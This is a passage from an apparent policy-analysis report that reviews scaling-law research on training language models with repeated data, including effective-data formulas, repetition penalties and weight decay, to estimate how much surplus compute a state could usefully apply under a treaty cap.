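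Anthropic tested a small repeated subset inside a mostly unique corpus, which resembles what a state would do with scarce specialist text. A run of 10^26 FLOP might make about seven passes through open mathematical text. If the extrapolation holds, that would already be harmful, because the model would have hundreds of billions of parameters. But no one has tested the extrapolation at that scale, and Essential AI's small model benefited from a mathematical collection that it was trained on about two and a half times.

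### The experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a developer repeats the whole corpus. They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some models went through their text as many as 1,500 times. Most of the text came from C4, a collection of web pages that Hoffmann and colleagues had also used. The smaller datasets were always subsets of the larger ones, so differences between runs came from repetition, not the choice of text.

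One set of experiments fixed the amount of unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied model size and the number of epochs. With 100 million tokens, about as much web text as remains in Basque or Slovenian after filtering, the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, or about 7,000 times the compute, gave the lowest loss, less than half that of the single-pass model. Using more compute than that made the loss worse. The gains were this large partly because a model trained on such a tiny corpus has a great deal left to learn.

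The other set fixed the compute and varied the amount of unique text. At each of three compute budgets, every model processed the same number of tokens, but some trained on each token once and others trained on a smaller corpus 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 or 44 times. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

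The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks, such as answering science questions and summarising articles, and rescaled the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The 8.7-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2 with all fresh text and 26.8 with four epochs, a difference well within random variation. Its average fell to 22.4 with 14 epochs and 18.3 with 44. Experiments on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text, showed the same pattern.

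The team also found that as compute increases, the number of epochs should grow slightly faster than model size. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model of 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs did better than one of 8.7 billion trained for seven. The developers of Galactica, a scientific model with 120 billion parameters, had instead favored model size over epochs. They trained it for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens and stopped when the held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new epochs, but the rises were brief. They calculate that, with the same compute, Galactica would have done better with 40 billion parameters and nearly 13 epochs.

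### The formula for effective data

To predict such results, the team needed to work out how many fresh tokens would give the same loss as a given amount of repeated text. This number is the effective data, written D'.

Suppose that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. If δ (delta) is zero, a repeat is as good as new text, and if it is one, a repeat is worthless. After R epochs on U unique tokens, the effective data is

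D' = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

However many terms the developer adds, the repeats can never be worth more than (1 − δ)/δ passes in total. Call this limit R*. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes approximately

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

The first U is the value of the first pass, and the rest is the value of the R − 1 repeats. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4, which means each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The table shows what this implies.

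| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Worth of the last pass alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 0.04 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues call R* roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, but this is slightly misleading. After 16 epochs, another pass over the same text is worth a little over a third of a pass over fresh text, while the average repeat up to then has been worth nearly two thirds. They say meaningful gains end at about this point.

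Extra parameters need a similar correction. In the Chinchilla law, a bigger model always lowers the loss by the same amount, even if it trains on a single token. But a model that has too little text to learn from can't put all its parameters to use. Let U_N be the best model size for reading U tokens once, which on C4 is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. The effective number of parameters, N', is then

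N' = U_N + U_N·R_N*·(1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/R_N*))

with R_N* = 5.3. A model ten times larger than the text calls for is worth 5.3 times U_N, and no model is worth more than 6.3 times. Parameters lose their value much faster than repeated tokens do, which is why the law favours more epochs over a bigger model.

The loss follows the Chinchilla law with the effective quantities in place of the real ones:

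L = 1.87 + 521/N'^0.353 + 1488/D'^0.353

These constants differ from Hoffmann and colleagues' because the team refitted the law to their C4 results. The refit assumed equal exponents, which makes the square-root rule exact.

### Ten times the cap's compute and no new text

The law was not developed for treaties, so the calculations below extend it to a new case. They assume that the permitted run already reads every good token once and uses the best model size for that text. A state with k = 10 would ideally use 3.2 times the tokens and 3.2 times the parameters. If it instead reads the same text 3.2 times, the formula treats this as equivalent to 3.0 passes over fresh text, and the larger model counts as 2.8 times the size of the original.

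The table compares ways of using the surplus compute. The last column gives the fresh-equivalent factor, which is the multiple of the cap's compute that would reach the same loss with unlimited fresh text.

| Use of a tenfold surplus | Loss above 1.87 that remains | Fresh-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same text once, model 10 times larger | 78% | 4 |
| Same model, 10 epochs | 74% | 5 |
| Model and epochs both 3.2 times | 69% | 8 |
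| Fresh text, best balance | 67% | 10 |

A state that used its surplus only to enlarge the model would waste more than half of it, but dividing the surplus between model size and epochs keeps about 8 of the 10. Shifting slightly more towards epochs, which is optimal under the scaling law, changes the result by less than 0.1.

A small compute surplus loses little to repetition, partly because the number of tokens needed grows slowly. With k = 3, a state reads its text 1.7 times, and at k = 16 it needs only four epochs. The first few passes keep most of their value, and the loss isn't very sensitive to the small shortfall. At k = 10, having 3.0 rather than 3.2 times the tokens raises the data term by less than 2 per cent. The excess parameters do more harm than the repetition, because they raise the model-size term by nearly 5 per cent.

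Large surpluses do much worse. With k = 100, the state needs ten epochs, which are worth 7.8 epochs of new text, and a model ten times larger, which is worth one 5.3 times larger. Under this law, no surplus without new text could be worth more than about 95 times the cap's compute.

Two of the paper's runs nearly test the tenfold case. In one, a model of 2.8 billion parameters trained once on 55 billion tokens. In the other, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained three times on 58 billion tokens and used ten times the compute, so it had a surplus of k = 10 and almost no extra text. The small model scored 20.9 and the large one 26.5, averaged over 18 of the 19 tasks and leaving out one that has only 56 questions and gives erratic scores. The large model scored 27.3 when it trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. So the state in this example would have got almost nine tenths of the gain that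 fresh text would have given it. This fraction is rough, because Muennighoff and colleagues didn't make this comparison and trained the large model only once in each setting.

The same calculation applies to the four-epoch result. The best model for a single pass over 44 billion tokens has about 2.2 billion parameters, so a model of 8.7 billion that reads them four times has k = 16. Its loss was 0.5 per cent above that of the fresh-text run, so by the paper's loss formula the surplus was worth about 13 times the cap's compute. The law predicts about 12.

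### How certain the constant is

R* = 15.4 is less precise than it looks. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of their law to the same 182 runs. In one, repeated tokens lose value but extra parameters do not. Another uses the original sum for both instead of the exponential approximation. The table gives the share of the variation in loss that each version explains, as reported in the paper. The other columns are calculated from the fitted constants.

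| Version of the law | Variation explained | Worth of 4 epochs | Worth of 16 epochs | Most that any number of epochs is worth | Fresh-equivalent factor at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeated tokens lose value | 74% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Both lose value, exponential formula | 78% | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 | 8 |
| Both lose value, original sum | 81% | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 | 7 |

The three versions differ widely on the ceiling for repeated data. The best-fitting one puts it at 96 passes and gives extra parameters a correspondingly low value. The runs alone aren't enough to determine how much of a disappointing result comes from the repeated text and how much from the oversized model. But all three versions give almost the same answer for a tenfold surplus, because those that give more value to repeated tokens give less to extra parameters. The effect of a small surplus is therefore much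 better established than the figure of 16 epochs.

Later work suggests that R* varies. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) refitted the law to new runs and found that the value of repetition levelled off by the second and third epochs. Chai and Xiong measured the value directly by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, in models of up to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees with the law. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. Under the 2023 formula, this would take about 25 epochs.

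A state with k = 10 needs only about three epochs, which is within the range where the studies mostly agree. At k = 100 it needs ten, which by Chai and Xiong's measurements is well past the point where repeated text is worth half as much as new text.

### Computer code and looser filters

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried mixing in computer code to get more tokens without new natural-language text. They trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing between 10 and 90 per cent of the C4 text with Python code. They judged the results by the language tasks rather than by loss, because a model trained on more code predicts code better and prose worse.

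Replacing up to half the text with code did not lower the average score at this size. It was 22.1 without code and 23.8 with half code, but fell to 19.3 with 90 per cent code. Much of the gain came from bAbI, a set of short puzzles about where people and objects have moved. The models scored zero on it without code and 23 with half code, perhaps because code taught them to keep track of changing states. With bAbI excluded, the average still rose slightly, from 23.4 to 23.8.

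In the smaller models, with 2.8 billion parameters, replacing half the C4 text with code lowered the average without bAbI from 22.0 to 20.1, and with OSCAR it fell from 19.6 to 17.9. The paper's conclusion that code doubles the available tokens therefore rests mainly on the larger models. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest doubling the data with code and training on the mixture for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens that should be about as good as fresh ones. By the square-root rule, that would be enough for a surplus of k = 64.

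A covert programme probably couldn't count on the doubling. The experiment started from text with everything that looked like code removed. Current corpora such as DeepSeek's already include code, so a state with a similar corpus has already used at least some of this source.

The other approach was to filter less. The team tested two common filters and repeated the surviving text until each model had processed as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Strict deduplication, which removes any document that shares a 100-character passage with another, cut C4 from about 178 billion tokens to 21 billion and didn't improve scores. At 4.2 billion parameters, the average score was 20.5 with the filter and 22.2 without it. On the noisier OSCAR, a milder form of the filter raised the average from 21.4 to 22.8. A developer with clean text can therefore relax this filter and keep several times as many tokens,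 but a developer with noisy text should not.

The second filter kept the quarter of documents that a small model trained on Wikipedia found easiest to predict. The team trained on the remaining 44 billion tokens about twice. On C4, the average score for the 4.2-billion-parameter model rose from 22.2 to 25.3, although the 2.8-billion model hardly changed. For the larger model, repeating the filtered text worked better than training once on about twice as much unfiltered text, so looser quality filters would have given worse results here. This is a small-scale version of the trade-off that Goyal and colleagues measured.

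### Runs whose loss rose

Under the law, the predicted loss can stop falling with further epochs but can't rise, because the formulas for D' and N' level off but never turn down. In the experiments, the loss of models trained for 44 epochs did rise partway through training, and the law seriously underestimates their final loss. On 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters ended with a clearly higher loss than models with between 200 million and 1 billion.

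Before fitting the constants, Muennighoff and colleagues removed the runs they could identify as harmed, along with most cases of double descent, in which the loss rises and later falls again as training continues. R* = 15.4 therefore describes runs that went reasonably well and cannot predict when repetition starts to do damage. They also fitted an alternative formula that lets the loss rise to 296 runs, including the harmed ones. It predicted that repeats would keep their value much longer than they did, so they dropped the formula.

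They defend their choice by arguing that a developer can stop training when the loss levels off, or use a smaller model, so there is little point in predicting how much the loss rises after that. They also suspect that better regularisation (techniques that keep a model from memorising its training text) would prevent the rise, but they hadn't tested this. They did test a different method for choosing training settings on oversized models, and it gave a higher loss than their usual settings.

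Stopping a covert run in time limits the damage from repetition but doesn't recover the compute. If repetition stops helping at five epochs instead of 16, a state may have no good use for a large part of its surplus compute. Chai and Xiong report that about a quarter of their comparable repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, an outcome that no formula of this kind can represent.

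The experiments were also small. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest fixed budget, 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, is about a hundredth of MIRI's proposed cap. A covert run with k = 10 at that cap would use about a thousand times that budget. The team also expected the returns to depend on training settings. They thought a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, would probably make repeated text lose its value sooner.

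## When more compute on fixed data stops helping

Under the effective-data law, a state that keeps repeating its text eventually stops improving its model but never makes it worse. In real training runs, too much repetition does make models worse. Two papers from 2026 fit laws that allow for this, and a third describes how well even the best-tuned model can do on a fixed amount of text. All three imply a limit on how much compute is useful for a given amount of text, but their estimates of that limit differ more than a hundredfold.

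### A penalty for repeated tokens

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Some runs read their text once and others up to 16 times. The team fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs, then used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher than predicted, and they treated the difference as the cost of repetition. This cost grew faster than the number of extra epochs, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula for it adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

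L = E + A/N^α + B/(R·U)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, so they still help. The last term is a penalty proportional to the number of extra epochs, R − 1, and to the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. The fitted value of P is 0.023. As R rises, the penalty grows without limit while the data term can only shrink towards zero, so the loss must eventually increase.

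A richer version has four constants:

penalty = P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Among the repeated runs, the effective-data law explains 58 per cent of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95 per cent and the four-constant penalty 99 per cent. The penalty forms also fit the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the effective-data law does, at 94 to 96 per cent against 87. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, P changed by only 5 per cent.

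The two versions can still give different penalties. For a model with 250 million parameters that reads 200 million tokens eight times, the penalty is 0.135 under the four-constant form and 0.20 under the one-constant form.

### Training the model that each law recommends

A law can fit old runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues tested this directly. For a fixed amount of text and compute, they used each law to predict the best model size and number of epochs, then trained that model. The table gives the recommended model and its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

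| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Four-constant penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

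The model recommended by the penalty law did best each time. From the second row to the third, compute doubled while the text stayed the same, and the models recommended by the two older laws got worse. The penalty law's model improved in perplexity, but its average error on 19 language tasks rose slightly, from 1.30 to 1.34.

Under the penalty law, the best choice at high compute is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. With text and compute fixed, a developer can only trade epochs against parameters, and the penalty grows faster with extra epochs (exponent 1.68) than with model size (exponent 1.35).

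Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the earlier team fitted its effective-data law. The earlier team used Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' C4 results, which explain only 71 per cent of the variation in the earlier team's own single-pass runs. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99 per cent, and they raise R_N*, which measures how quickly extra parameters lose their value, from 5.3 to about 3,300. Extra parameters then lose effectively no value, and the law also recommends larger models.

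This doesn't account for Muennighoff and colleagues' test on 25 billion tokens, in which the smaller model trained for more epochs had the lower loss. That run used about 50 times the compute of one optimal pass over its text, while the runs in the table used 130 to 270 times. Both teams may be right within the range of compute they tested.

### Extra epochs and unique tokens per parameter

Chai and Xiong measured the cost of repetition without relying on a fitted law for fresh text. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text from Common Crawl, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. For every repeated run they trained a second model of the same size on the same number of tokens, all of them new. The gap between the two losses is the excess loss. Across the grid it depends on a single quantity:

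z = (R − 1)·N/U

This is the same combination as in the one-constant penalty. The excess loss is

0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte

which explains 96 per cent of the variation among the 113 runs with a measurable gap. Bits per byte is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. At four bytes per token, one bit per byte is about 2.8 in the units of loss used so far, so the penalty at z = 1 is about 0.06. Lovelace and colleagues' figure is 0.023. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting, and that probably accounts for much of the difference.

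For a run with τ tokens per parameter, z equals R(R − 1)/τ. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter give z = 0.6 and an excess loss of about 0.012 bits per byte. The formula does not depend on the size of the model, provided that N includes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers.

The same runs gave a formula for the number of epochs after which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones:

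2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs

The number rises with tokens per parameter because more unique text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text. But Chai and Xiong acknowledge that Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the value of repeated tokens falls as tokens per parameter increase. Qin and colleagues inferred that value from a fitted law and tuned weight decay for each run, so the disagreement is unresolved.

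In another set of runs Chai and Xiong kept the text at 1 billion tokens and varied the model from 14 million to 2 billion parameters. Each of the five largest models reached its lowest loss at a different point:

| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

After 32 epochs, the 2-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.50 bits per byte higher than after one epoch. The three smallest models showed no clear rise even at 64 epochs.

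The number of epochs a model tolerates therefore depends on how much unique text it has per parameter. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In a covert run, the model normally grows while the text doesn't, so unique text per parameter falls and the model tolerates fewer epochs.

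### The compute ceiling

The penalty can be written in terms of compute. Let k be the compute of a run divided by that of one optimal pass over the same text. If the text runs out exactly at the treaty cap, k is the surplus factor. One optimal pass uses a model with U/τ parameters, where τ is about 20. A run that makes the model n times larger and reads the text R times has k = nR, so

z = (R − 1)·n/τ = (k/τ)·(1 − 1/R)

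Splitting the compute differently avoids most of the penalty only if the run hardly repeats its text. Training for two epochs already incurs half of the largest penalty possible at that k, and training for four incurs three quarters.

If the state divides its surplus equally, with n and R both equal to √k, the avoidable loss shrinks slowly, roughly as k^−0.18 by Muennighoff and colleagues' constants, while the penalty grows roughly in proportion to k. The ceiling is the k beyond which more compute adds more to the penalty than it takes off the avoidable loss, so the total loss starts to rise.

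The table compares this calculation with the compute at which each team found its lowest loss. The calculated column combines Muennighoff and colleagues' constants for fresh text with the penalty fitted to each set of runs. None of the papers uses this combination.

| Unique tokens | Runs | Calculated ceiling (k) | Lowest loss found at (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,500 | about 7,000 |
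| 250 million | Lovelace and colleagues | 200 | about 270 |
| 500 million | Lovelace and colleagues | 160 | about 270 |
| 500 million | Chai and Xiong | 70 | about 43 |

Lovelace and colleagues' figures come from models they trained with ordinary weight decay. With 250 million tokens, perplexity fell from 23.4 at k = 160 to 22.9 at k = 270, then rose to 23.1 at k = 530. With 500 million, it fell from 18.5 at k = 130 to 17.7 at k = 270, then rose to 18.2 at k = 400.

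Chai and Xiong's figure is the lowest point of a fitted surface. For 500 million tokens, that point is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. One pass over the same data at their optimum of 25 tokens per parameter takes 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which gives the factor of 43. For 1 billion tokens, the fitted minimum is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, which takes 41 times as much compute as one pass.

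But 43 is not a true ceiling. The fitted surface leaves out runs with fewer than five tokens per parameter, and according to the paper, larger models in that range would bring further gains. The paper's other experiments support this. In the runs on 1 billion tokens, the largest model, with 2 billion parameters and trained for four epochs, had the lowest loss. It used about 200 times the compute of one pass, and a still larger model might have done better.

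### Why the estimates range from 43 to 7,000

The figure of 7,000 is rough. For the best models, Muennighoff and colleagues give ranges of 20 to 60 times the parameters and 20 to 60 times the epochs, and these multiply to at most 3,600.

The difference in the amount of text explains little of the gap. A model trained on 100 million tokens has more left to learn than one trained on 500 million, but by the calculation above this raises the ceiling by only about 60 per cent.

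The training recipe explains more. Fitting the one-constant penalty to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs gives P = 0.0029, an eighth of the value for Lovelace and colleagues' own runs and about a twentieth of the value for Chai and Xiong's. This difference alone moves the ceiling more than tenfold. The corpus is unlikely to be the cause, since switching between two versions of FineWeb hardly changed P. The architecture, optimiser, learning rate and length of training passages all differed, however. Stronger regularisation lowers P much further.

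The remaining gap probably comes from the range of models each team tried. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on 100 million tokens, including some enormous for so little text, while Chai and Xiong's surface stops at 361 million parameters. The error in the Chinchilla constants explains the conflicting advice on model size, but it matters less here because the 7,000 comes from measured losses, not from the law.

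### The best a tuned model can do

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked how low the loss can go on a given amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations they searched for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay.

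In the Chinchilla law the model-size term and the data term are separate, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues found that the benefit grows with the model. A small model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens, so 400 million help it little. A large one can, and for it the shortage is costly. They proposed a law, SoftQ, that ties the two together:

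L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When the model is small, the first term inside the bracket dominates and extra text makes little difference. As the model grows, the second term comes to dominate, and adding parameters then makes little difference. The constant ρ sets how sharp this transition is.

The team fitted each law to the runs on 100 to 300 million tokens, then used it to predict the loss at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for a version of the effective-data law. SoftQ also fitted an independent set of runs by Kim and colleagues far better than the others.

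SoftQ never predicts a rise in loss with model size, because it describes the best-tuned run at each size, and a developer who overfits can always stop earlier or regularise more. In this picture the ceiling is a level of loss that no amount of compute gets below. For an infinitely large model, SoftQ puts that level at

0.306 + 2.249·U^−0.125

with U in billions of tokens. At 100 million tokens this gives 3.31, and the 1.4-billion model had already reached 3.34. A developer with unlimited compute would therefore gain almost nothing more from it, while ten times the text would cut the part of the loss above 0.306 by a quarter.

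The formula is unreliable far outside its range. At 18 trillion tokens it gives a loss of about 1.0, well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a perfect predictor. The two teams used different text and tokenisers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### What a state repeats, and in what order

All these laws are based on the number of tokens and passes. Chai and Xiong also varied the arrangement of the repeats while keeping these numbers fixed. In one experiment they split the text into blocks and showed the model each block several times in a row. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole text once per epoch. Changing the order of the blocks within an epoch made almost no difference.

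The type of text also matters. The paper reports training a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, using 200 million tokens from each for up to 16 epochs. Loss fell on all seven for the first four or eight epochs, then rose most on sources with low unigram entropy, where a few tokens make up much of the text. Code from GitHub had the lowest entropy, and its loss ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books did not rise. This is likely because a model learns predictable text in fewer passes and starts to memorise its details sooner.

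In a larger experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs was between 2.5 and 3.1 for code, compared with about four for web text. Twelve epochs were still better than one for web text, but for code they were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte. This is a problem for a covert programme, because code is one of the specialist kinds of text it would most want to repeat.

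In practice a state would train on some of its text repeatedly and on the rest once. Chai and Xiong tested this with 45-million-parameter models, using nine mixtures of fresh and repeated text from each of three sources. Every mixture did worse than all-fresh text, but the damage was about a quarter of what the whole-corpus law implies. In their fitted formula, the damage grows slightly faster than the repeated share of the text and roughly in proportion to the number of extra repeats. Under the whole-corpus law, it grows with roughly the square of the number of repeats. When half of a training run came from text repeated eight times, the excess loss was about 0.03 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and 0.02 at 1.2 billion. With two repeats it was at most about 0.004.

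If a run at the larger size drew a tenth of its tokens from text repeated eight times, the penalty under the formula would be about 0.004 bits per byte. A 10^26 FLOP run that went through the open mathematical text seven times would be similar. If the formula holds for such a small share, repeating scarce mathematics would do little harm to general performance, but the formula doesn't predict how much mathematics the model would learn.

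Spreading the repeats over more of the data also helps. Runs that drew half of their tokens from a subset seen twice had a lower loss than runs that drew a third from a smaller subset seen four times, though both had the same number of unique tokens. The difference was small, at 0.004 bits per byte, but it appeared in all 18 comparisons.

These findings cover up to 32 repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky and colleagues replayed a tenth of the tokens up to 20,000 times, according to Chai and Xiong. The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, as Hernandez and colleagues had found in 2022.

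A state couldn't easily correct a bad choice partway through training. In one comparison, a run that drew half its tokens from text repeated 32 times looked much worse at the halfway point than a run that read its whole corpus eight times. The first run became the better one only in the last tenth of training, when the learning rate was falling.

### What happens at the scale of a treaty cap

The models in these experiments are far smaller than those a treaty would limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a permitted run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, where general text starts to run short, would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens. Chai and Xiong's grid stops at 361 million parameters, and their largest model in any experiment has 2 billion.

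Repeating data should be less attractive at larger scale. At a given number of epochs and tokens per parameter, z and therefore the penalty are the same for small and large models, but the avoidable loss shrinks as models grow. With Muennighoff and colleagues' constants, that loss is 2.5 for one optimal pass over 500 million tokens and 0.06 for one over 18 trillion. Lovelace and colleagues' P gives a penalty of 0.014 for four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, which is negligible next to 2.5 but nearly a quarter of 0.06.

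The largest relevant experiment supports that penalty. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs, and its loss was 0.5 per cent higher than that of an equivalent model trained on fresh text. By their formula, the gap is about 0.011. Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant law predicts 0.014, although this model is eight times larger than any they fitted. Chai and Xiong's law predicts about 0.03, the four-constant law 0.04, and the P fitted to all of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs only 0.002.

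That surplus of k = 16 was worth about 13 times the compute of one pass. If the penalty stays at 0.011, the same split at 18 trillion tokens would be worth only about four times the compute of one pass. The calculated ceiling for a state that increases both its model size and its number of epochs would fall to about k = 8 with Lovelace and colleagues' P and k = 4 with Chai and Xiong's law.

A state could do better by training on the data only once and putting all the surplus compute into a larger model, since z is zero for a single pass. The next table gives the fresh-equivalent factor for the best split under each law, at a cap of 10^26 FLOP with 18 trillion tokens. These are calculations from the published constants, and no source applies them to a treaty.

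| Surplus factor k | Effective-data law | Penalty with P from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | Penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, or of Chai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 100 | 41 | 18 | 18 |

In the last column, the best run reads its text only once at every k, and in the middle column the same is true at k = 100. So at k = 100 these penalty laws give about 18, the same as the crude estimate for a state that doesn't repeat its data. Small surpluses keep most of their value under any of the laws, but at k = 30 and above, the choice of law changes the answer by a factor of about two.

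The result is sensitive to the constants used for fresh text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, avoidable loss at this scale is almost twice as large, and a little repetition still helps until about k = 15.

It also assumes that the penalty does not change with model size, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the four-constant law, the penalty at a given number of epochs and tokens per parameter grows roughly as the square root of model size. In one of Chai and Xiong's sweeps, it shrinks at about the same rate. Going from 8.7 billion to 900 billion parameters would make the penalty ten times larger under the four-constant law and eight times smaller under the trend in that sweep. The four-constant law overestimates the penalty in the 8.7-billion-parameter run more than threefold, which is evidence against the tenfold increase.

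Repetition should help less in larger models, even though the best number of epochs on web text hardly changed over a fiftyfold range of model sizes in Chai and Xiong's runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. Two effects cancel in those runs. By their fitted exponent, the benefit of more text halves over that range. The penalty for repetition also halves, because embeddings take up more than half of the smallest model and less than a tenth of the largest. That share has little room left to fall in bigger models, so the best number of epochs should start to fall. By the same exponents, it would be about two at 90 billion parameters, compared with four at 1.2 billion.

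If the state put its whole surplus into model size at k = 100, the covert model would have about 90 trillion parameters and only one token for every five parameters. The Chinchilla law assumes that a larger model always helps, but nobody has tested this with so little text per parameter at a comparable scale. The assumption can fail in small models. When Xu and colleagues trained for a single epoch on 100 million tokens, the loss rose from 4.87 at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion. Those runs were very short, so the training settings may partly explain the increase. If the same thing happened in a covert run, the state would have to stop enlarging its model well before k = 100, and the bottom row of the table would overstate the benefit.

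## Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

The estimates of how much compute can usefully be applied to a fixed amount of text mostly assumed a single model with ordinary regularisation to limit overfitting. A developer with spare compute can regularise more strongly, train several models and combine them, and then compress the result into one model that takes little compute to run.

### Weight decay

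Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps producing gradients that enlarge it. Patterns that recur across many documents do this more often than the details of a single passage, so strong weight decay makes memorising harder.

Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, this multiplies every parameter by 0.9999 at each step, and a setting of 3.2 multiplies it by 0.9968. Over 1,000 steps, a parameter that receives no gradient from the training text shrinks by about 10 per cent at the usual setting and 96 per cent at the stronger one.

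Kim and colleagues first trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual weight decay, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The lowest loss was 3.75, from a model with 600 million parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model (150 million parameters) and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With this tuning the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

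L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. A single model that grew without limit would therefore approach a loss of 3.43. To express the gain in data, the team calculated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched the standard recipe on 2.1 times as much text, and the limit of 3.43 corresponds to 2.3 times.

These gains need a very large compute surplus. The standard recipe's best run used about 240 times the compute of one optimal pass over the text. At that compute, the formula gives the regularised recipe a loss of 3.78, which is no better than the standard recipe's. The 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1,100 times the compute of one optimal pass.

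Lovelace and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised only weight decay, from 0.1 to 1.0. P, the coefficient that measures the penalty for repeating text, fell by about 70 per cent. But the loss after a single pass got worse, so strong weight decay only helps once a developer repeats its text a lot. They used their scaling law to choose the best model for each setting and then trained it. The table gives the perplexity, with k again measured against one optimal pass over the same text.

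| Unique tokens | k | Usual weight decay (0.1) | Strong weight decay (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 160 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 250 million | 270 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 250 million | 530 | 23.1 | 20.3 |
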